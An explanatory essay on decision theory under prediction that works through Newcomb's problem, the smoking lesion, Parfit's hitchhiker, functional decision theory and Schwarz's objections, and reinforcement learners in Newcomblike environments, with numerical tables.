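Suppose a student's forecasts of her exam marks are 8 marks too high on average, with a spread of 5. A stranger who has only her past marks makes forecasts that are 1 mark too high on average, but their spread is 8 because he doesn't know how much she has revised.

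| Forecast | Bias | Spread | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student's | 8 | 5 | 64 + 25 = 89 |
| The stranger's | 1 | 8 | 1 + 64 = 65 |
| The average of the two | 4.5 | about 4.7 | about 42.5 |
| The student's, less 5 marks | 3 | 5 | 9 + 25 = 34 |

The stranger's forecast is better than the student's, although he knows much less about her, because her bias more than cancels out the benefit of her private knowledge. If their errors are unrelated, averaging the two forecasts is better than using either alone. But the student's own forecast is the best of all once she notices her optimism and takes 5 marks off.

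An outsider is likely to predict an agent better than it predicts itself when the agent wants a particular answer, when habits or circumstances matter more than intentions, and when there is a good record of similar cases. The agent is likely to predict better when the important facts are private or recent and it has no strong reason to prefer one answer. A woman who bought a train ticket this morning knows where she will be tonight better than someone who has studied her movements for ten years. She also has some control over whether her predictions come true. If she says she will phone her mother at six, she can set an alarm to remind herself.

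An outsider who predicts an agent better than it predicts itself can lose that advantage by sharing the forecast. A student who hears that a stranger expects her to get 78 may correct her own forecast of 82, or she may study harder and get 84. In the second case the stranger's forecast is wrong, but hearing it helps her.

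## How should an agent choose when someone else can predict it?

An outside predictor can act on its forecast and so change an agent's options, even if the agent never hears the forecast. For instance, a shop that expects a customer to pay full price may never offer her a discount. The standard example is *Newcomb's problem*, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969.

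Nora can take a closed box, or both the closed box and an open one that holds $1,000. Earlier, a predictor examined her. It put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expected her to take only that box, and nothing if it expected her to take both. Nora knows all this and knows that the predictor is usually right, but she doesn't know what it predicted.

| | The predictor expected one box | The predictor expected both |
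|---|---|---|
| Take the closed box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

People who take only the closed box usually leave with $1 million, and people who take both boxes usually leave with $1,000. That seems a good reason to take only the closed box. The reason to take both is that the predictor has already filled the closed box or left it empty, and either way Nora gets $1,000 more by taking both. Nozick found that people divided almost evenly on the problem and that many thought the other half were just being silly.

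*Evidential decision theory* judges an option by how well the agent should expect things to go, given that she takes it. Let R be the probability that the predictor is right about Nora, whichever option she takes. Then

V(one box) = R × 1,000,000

V(both boxes) = 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000

If R is 0.9, taking one box is worth $900,000 and taking both is worth $101,000. Taking one box is worth more when 2,000,000 × R is greater than 1,001,000, which means R is above 0.5005. The predictor only has to be slightly better than a coin flip, because the million is so much larger than the $1,000. If the closed box could hold only $10,000, R would have to be above 0.55.

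Under *causal decision theory*, only the effects of Nora's choice count. She can't change what is in the closed box, so she uses the same probability q that it is full for both options:

U(one box) = q × 1,000,000

U(both boxes) = q × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Taking both is worth $1,000 more for every value of q, however accurate the predictor is.

A one-boxer can object that two-boxers end up poorer. The two-boxer can reply that every one-boxer could have had another $1,000 by taking both boxes. A friend who could see inside the closed box would want Nora to take both, whether the closed box was full or empty.

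The *smoking lesion problem* is harder for the evidential theory. Suppose that a lesion causes both smoking and cancer, and that smoking itself doesn't cause cancer. If a woman who enjoys smoking refrains, that suggests she lacks the lesion. On a simple version of the evidential theory, she should therefore refrain, even though refraining does nothing for her health. Defenders of the theory answer that she can already feel her craving, so she would learn nothing more about the lesion from her choice. Once she takes the craving into account, she should smoke on either theory.

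### What the predictor knows about Nora

Self-knowledge can also remove the disagreement about Newcomb's problem. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) shows how someone could build a predictor from ordinary statistics. In one example, the predictor sorts people into two groups and predicts each person's choice from how often their group takes one box. The table applies the example's percentages to 1,000 people.

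| | People | Take one box | Take both | How often the predictor fills the closed box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 800 | 40 | 760 | about 14% of the time, at random |
| Group B | 200 | 110 | 90 | always |

About 116 of the 150 one-boxers find the million, and about 654 of the 850 two-boxers find the closed box empty. The predictor is therefore right about 77% of the time for either choice. If Nora doesn't know her group, taking one box is worth $770,000 on the evidential theory and taking both is worth $231,000.

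If she knows her group and how the predictor treats it, she should take both boxes on either theory. Whatever she chooses, the million is certain to be there if she is in group B and has a 14% chance of being there if she is in group A. The theories disagree only when she doesn't know her group, because only then is her choice evidence about it. Neal thinks this ignorance is realistic if the groups depend on something like brain volume or a gene.

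Neal concludes that Nora should take both boxes even if she doesn't know her group, since she would take both whichever group she learned she was in. The philosopher Arif Ahmed, who defends the evidential theory, objects that she faces a different problem before she learns her group, because her choice is still evidence about it. But Neal's conclusion seems right for this predictor. One-boxers are richer because more of them belong to group B, and Nora can't join group B by turning down the $1,000.

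### Deciding from the inside

Nora's causal calculation includes the boxes and the money but leaves out her own decision process. Critics usually count this as a flaw in causal decision theory. The blogger dadadarren argues in *Perspective Based Reasoning Could Absolve CDT* that the calculation *should* leave out the decision-maker.

On this view, all reasoning starts from someone's perspective. A person knows which body is hers because she experiences being that person, and she couldn't learn this from any physical fact about the body. When she studies the world, she studies what acts on her from outside, and that doesn't include herself as the one studying.

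The essay compares a decision-maker to a Plinko board, where a ball bounces down through pegs into one of several slots. Someone who studies the pegs may be able to predict the slot, but it would be absurd to say the board *decided* where to put the ball. The essay holds that the same is true of a computer or a brain, however complex. Analysed from outside, a brain is a machine producing an output, so on this view decisions exist only from the first-person standpoint.

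Newcomb's problem mixes the two standpoints. The predictor treats Nora as a Plinko board, but when we ask what she should do, we treat her as someone with a decision to make. An earlier post by dadadarren, *Should VS Would and Newcomb’s Paradox*, separates what a person *would* do from what she *should* do. A designer building a machine to face the predictor should make it take one box, while Nora, standing in front of the boxes, should take both. dadadarren considers both answers correct and thinks the paradox comes from trying to combine them.

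To make Newcomb's problem a real decision, dadadarren removes the analysis of Nora and treats the predictor's accuracy as a base rate. Suppose 90% of people take one box and the predictor expects everyone to do so. It is right 90% of the time and always fills the closed box, so Nora gets $1,001,000 by taking both. This is correct, but it doesn't favour the causal theory. If Nora knows what the predictor does, her choice tells her nothing about the box, so she should also take both on the evidential theory. The predictor is also wrong about every two-boxer, whereas Newcomb's problem normally requires it to be accurate about both kinds of people.

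The view gives a similar account of *Parfit's hitchhiker*. A man is dying in the desert. A driver will take him to the city if he will pay her $1,000 once they arrive. She can't make him pay, but she can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Once he is safe in the city, he gains nothing by paying. According to dadadarren, when the driver asks whether he will pay, he is predicting what a later self will do, not making a decision. He makes the decision in the city, where it is rational not to pay.

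The two answers may be consistent, but the man is still left in the desert because he can't honestly say that he will pay. The essay's solution is *precommitment*, which means binding oneself in advance to a later action. If the man could sign over the money before getting into the car, he would be deciding before the moment the driver is trying to predict. Under the causal theory, he should sign because signing causes the rescue.

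A commenter asks how the agent would work this out. dadadarren replies that it should ask what kind of machine or brain would do well in the experiment. That is a sensible question, but to answer it the agent has to treat its later self as something it can predict, so its model still includes itself at a later time.

### A predictor that examines the individual

In the comments on *Should VS Would and Newcomb's Paradox*, dadadarren tests the view on a much weaker predictor by imagining being right about people 51% of the time. You pocket a sealed envelope from dadadarren that may contain $1 million, and then $1,000 appears on the table. Would leaving the $1,000 there make you richer?

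One commenter answers that it depends on where the 51% comes from. The table shows the evidential value of leaving the money in three cases from the exchange.

| How the predictor works | Average gain from leaving the $1,000 |
|---|---|
| It expects everyone to take the money, and 51% do | −$1,000 |
| It reads 2% of people with 90% accuracy and learns nothing about the rest, and you don't know if you are one of the 2% | +$15,000 |
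| It reads you in particular with 51% accuracy | +$19,000 |

In the last case, agents who leave the $1,000 have a 51% chance of the million, and those who take it have a 49% chance. Those who leave it therefore get $19,000 more on average. dadadarren would still take the $1,000 and sees no good reason to stop taking it at any particular level of predictor accuracy. Evidential decision theory sets the threshold at 50.05%, but that won't persuade anyone who thinks only an action's effects should count.

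The base-rate reading fits the first case but not the other two, where the predictor has examined individuals. On the perspective-based view, nobody in those two cases is therefore making a decision. But you still have to take the $1,000 or leave it, just as the woman who trusted her friend's prediction still had to decide whether to adopt a child. Neal's predictor also examines individuals, and he can defend two-boxing without denying that people can make decisions even when they are predictable. So the claim that the two standpoints can't be combined fails this test, though the advice to take both boxes may pass it.

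A predictor that simulates Nora is harder still for the view. Neal argues that near-perfect accuracy about people would require a simulation of their thoughts. Nobody can do this, and it may be impossible. But if the simulation were conscious and its experience matched Nora's, then Nora, while deciding, couldn't tell whether she was the real person or the simulation. If she is real, taking one box costs $1,000. If she is the simulation, her choice of one box causes the predictor to put in the million. Suppose that she thinks each equally likely, and that even as a simulation she would want the real Nora to get the money. The causal advantage of taking one box is then

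0.5 × (−1,000) + 0.5 × 1,000,000 = $499,500

Causal decision theory therefore favours taking one box here. dadadarren rejects probabilities about which of several observers one is, and so would not accept a probability of one half. But any probability above about one in a thousand also favours one box. Nora can reach this conclusion only if she considers that she may be part of the predictor's machinery, which she can't do if she leaves herself out of her model of the world.

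### Functional decision theory

An embedded agent like Emmy has to reason about herself as well as the rest of the world. *Functional Decision Theory*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, treats an agent's decision process as a mathematical function that takes in a situation and returns a choice. In their theory, the agent should choose the output that would have the best results, counting its effects everywhere the function is computed.

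They compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If one correctly shows that 6,288 + 1,048 is 7,336, the other will show the same if it works, although neither affects the other. Similarly, a good predictor has a model of Nora's decision function, so when she imagines taking one box, she should also imagine the model returning "one box" and the predictor filling the closed box. In *Notes on Can You Control the Past*, Soares adds that he doesn't think he personally controls the past. He says the closed box is full because his algorithm takes one box and the predictor examined that algorithm.

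A lesion contains no model of anyone's decision. A functional decision theorist therefore assumes that her chance of cancer is the same whether or not she smokes, so she smokes. The table compares the three theories, using the simple version of evidential decision theory.

| Problem | Causal | Evidential | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | both boxes | one box | one box |
| Smoking lesion | smoke | refrain | smoke |
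| Parfit's hitchhiker, once in the city | don't pay | don't pay | pay |
| Newcomb's problem with both boxes transparent and full | both boxes | both boxes | one box |

The hitchhiker problem shows how an agent can gain by following functional decision theory. Suppose that being left in the desert is as bad as losing $1,000,000, and that the driver is right 99% of the time about both payers and non-payers. Someone who would pay loses 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = $10,990 on average. Someone who wouldn't pay loses 0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000 on average. A functional decision theorist pays once she reaches the city, as she would have committed to doing in the desert, so she doesn't need a contract to bind her.

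The last row is the hardest to accept, because Nora can see the million and nothing stops her from taking the extra $1,000 as well. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this problem has the same structure as the hitchhiker's, where many people think it right to pay. In both, the agent already has the large benefit and can end up $1,000 richer by acting in a way that a good predictor would have punished. They suggest that people may judge the two differently because refusing to pay in the hitchhiker's problem means betraying someone who saved your life.

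### Schwarz's objections

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, finds some of this advice insane. Suppose a man can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 once. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, and rarely threatens people who won't. According to Schwarz, a functional decision theorist refuses to pay, because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. But this man is already being blackmailed, and refusing can't prevent that now.

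In this example, the better policy depends on how accurate the blackmailer is. Suppose that ruin costs $1,000,000, and that the blackmailer threatens exactly the people it expects to pay and predicts each person correctly with probability R. People who would pay lose R × $1 on average, and people who would refuse lose (1 − R) × $1,000,000. Refusing is the better policy only if R is above about 0.999999, so someone who judges policies by their average results should pay a blackmailer who is right 99% of the time. A blackmailer accurate enough to make refusing worthwhile would threaten a refuser less than once in a million times. This makes the objection less damaging, but a refuser who is threatened still loses $1,000,000 to save $1.

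Schwarz also questions whether functional decision theorists do better. Among people already being blackmailed, those who pay do better, and among people looking at two full boxes, those who take both do better. Functional decision theorists do better only if we also count which situations people get into. Schwarz accepts that purely selfish agents might do better over their lifetimes with the functional theory, but he thinks the right test is how well a theory does across many decision problems, however they arose. He adds that someone could set out to punish people who follow the functional theory. Yudkowsky and Soares call such a test unfair because it punishes agents for how they decide rather than for what they do or would do. Schwarz replies that a causal decision theorist can call Newcomb's problem unfair too, because the result depends on a box whose contents she can't control.

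In another of Schwarz's examples, a man knows that having children would make him miserable. He believes his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist and be miserable. So if he follows the theory too, he has children, although his choice can't affect whether he was born. Schwarz sees no sense in which followers of the theory do better here, even on average. This seems a stronger objection than the blackmail case, because the bad result doesn't depend on a rare mistake by a predictor.

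The theory also requires agents to imagine something impossible. A function that returns "one box" for a given situation can't return "both boxes" for it, any more than 6,288 + 1,048 can equal 7,000. As in the five-and-ten problem, ordinary logic allows any conclusion to be drawn from an impossible premise. Schwarz points out that Nora could conclude that the closed box is empty, that it is full, or that it contains a round square. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a satisfactory account of such reasoning and call this their theory's main drawback. They reply that mathematicians reason sensibly about conjectures that may turn out to be impossible.

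Schwarz would change what the agent wants instead of its decision theory. On the causal theory, a man too proud to give in should refuse the blackmailer, since he prefers ruin to paying. Two prisoners who care about each other will cooperate without needing a theory about shared functions. Such agents would still take both of Newcomb's boxes, but Schwarz thinks that situation practically never arises.

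### A learner without a self-model

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, 2021) think similar situations are common when AI systems deal with people. Suppose engineers test a self-driving car by having it choose at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers can't tell which kind of day it is, and the careful days look better because they bring fewer accidents. But once the car is always careful, other drivers learn this and start to cut it off. The results depend both on what the car does that day and on its *policy*, the probabilities with which it chooses its actions.

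Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and reward. A *value-based* learner estimates the reward for each action, usually takes the action with the highest estimate, and sometimes tries the others. The simple learners that Bell and colleagues study have no self-model, because their estimates are about actions, not their own policy.

In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the learner's policy but not how each random choice will turn out. The open box is worth 5, and the closed box, when full, is worth 10. If the learner takes one box with probability p, the closed box is full with probability p. One box then brings 10p on average and both bring 10p + 5. The average reward for the whole policy is

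p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

| Probability of taking one box | Reward for one box | Reward for both | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 14 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

In every row, taking both brings 5 more, so the learner does it more often. This makes the predictor fill the closed box less often, and both rewards fall. The learner lowers its estimates but cannot represent that its own policy caused the fall, and it ends up with 5 when it could have had 10.

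A policy is *ratifiable* if every action it uses is a best action for an agent that follows that policy. Always taking one box fails this test, because an agent with that policy would get 15 if it took both. Bell and colleagues prove that any policy a value-based learner settles on must be ratifiable. The proof assumes that the learner eventually almost always takes the action with the highest estimated value, and that its estimates become accurate. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is always to take both boxes. A learner could settle on one box if it stopped testing the two-box option early enough, but only because it would never find out that taking both brought more.

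Some learners never settle. In *Death in Damascus*, a traveller can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Death has already gone to the city where he expects the traveller to be, and the traveller survives only in the other one. Suppose surviving is worth 10, dying is worth 0, and Death knows the traveller's policy. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city with probability 1/2. This is also the best policy, with an average value of 5.

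Now suppose the traveller is a learner that usually takes the action with the higher estimate but occasionally picks one at random, and does so less often over time.

1. If its estimate for Damascus is higher, it nearly always stays there.
2. Death therefore nearly always waits in Damascus, and the estimate for Damascus falls.
3. Once that estimate is below the one for Aleppo, the learner nearly always flees.
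4. Death now waits in Aleppo, and the estimate for Aleppo falls until the learner switches back.

This learner always strongly favours one city, so it can never settle on choosing each half the time. A learner whose probabilities change smoothly with its estimates can do better. In experiments on a version where Aleppo is less dangerous, such a learner reliably found the best policy if its randomness decreased slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues construct a problem with three actions in which even this learner almost surely never settles. That problem has only one ratifiable policy, and whenever the learner gets close to it, what it learns tends to push it away.

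A learner that estimated the value of whole *policies* could learn that reward rises with p in Newcomb's problem, and would then come to take one box. According to Bell and colleagues, earlier work usually finds that these learners end up with the best policy they consider. Such learners therefore need only a very simple self-model that records how often they take each action and how well that goes.

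### Committing in advance or asking the predictor

Nora can recover most of what a predictor costs her if she acts early enough. Suppose she follows causal decision theory and the predictor is right 99% of the time. If she does nothing beforehand, she will take both boxes and get 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = $11,000 on average. If she binds herself to take one box before the predictor examines her, she gets at least $990,000, and more if the predictor can see that she is bound. The commitment is therefore worth at least $979,000 to her. In general it is worth

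(2R − 1) × 1,000,000 − 1,000

which is positive when R is above 0.5005. This is the accuracy at which an evidential decision theorist starts taking one box, so the two theories agree about what Nora should arrange beforehand. They disagree only once the boxes are in front of her, when a promise to take one box can't put anything in it. For the same reason, as Yudkowsky and Soares note, a causal decision theorist would change how she decides in future problems of this kind but not in one that has already begun.

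To commit, Nora has to know that the examination is coming, find some way to bind herself, and give up the $1,000. The learner couldn't commit on its own, because it has no estimate of the payoff from its policy.

Asking the predictor what it expects is worth much less in Newcomb's problem. Once the boxes are ready, a causal decision theorist will take both, whatever she hears. Neal considers a case in which she could pay $500 to find out which kind of person she is, and concludes that she should keep her money and take both boxes. Asking can lose an evidential decision theorist a lot of money. She will take both boxes once she knows what is in the closed one, so a predictor who foresees that she will ask will probably leave it empty. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, being told lowers her average payoff from $990,000 to $11,000. Yudkowsky and Soares note that she would pay for a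 blindfold if both boxes were transparent.

The traveller in Damascus has much more to gain by asking. If Death has already left for Aleppo and can't turn back, the answer is worth the full 10, because the traveller can stay in Damascus. But if Death has to predict where the traveller will go after hearing the answer, any city he names will be wrong, as with the diner's friend who had to show her forecast. Death therefore has good reason to say nothing. The traveller's best remaining option is to toss a coin that Death can't predict, which gives an even chance of survival.
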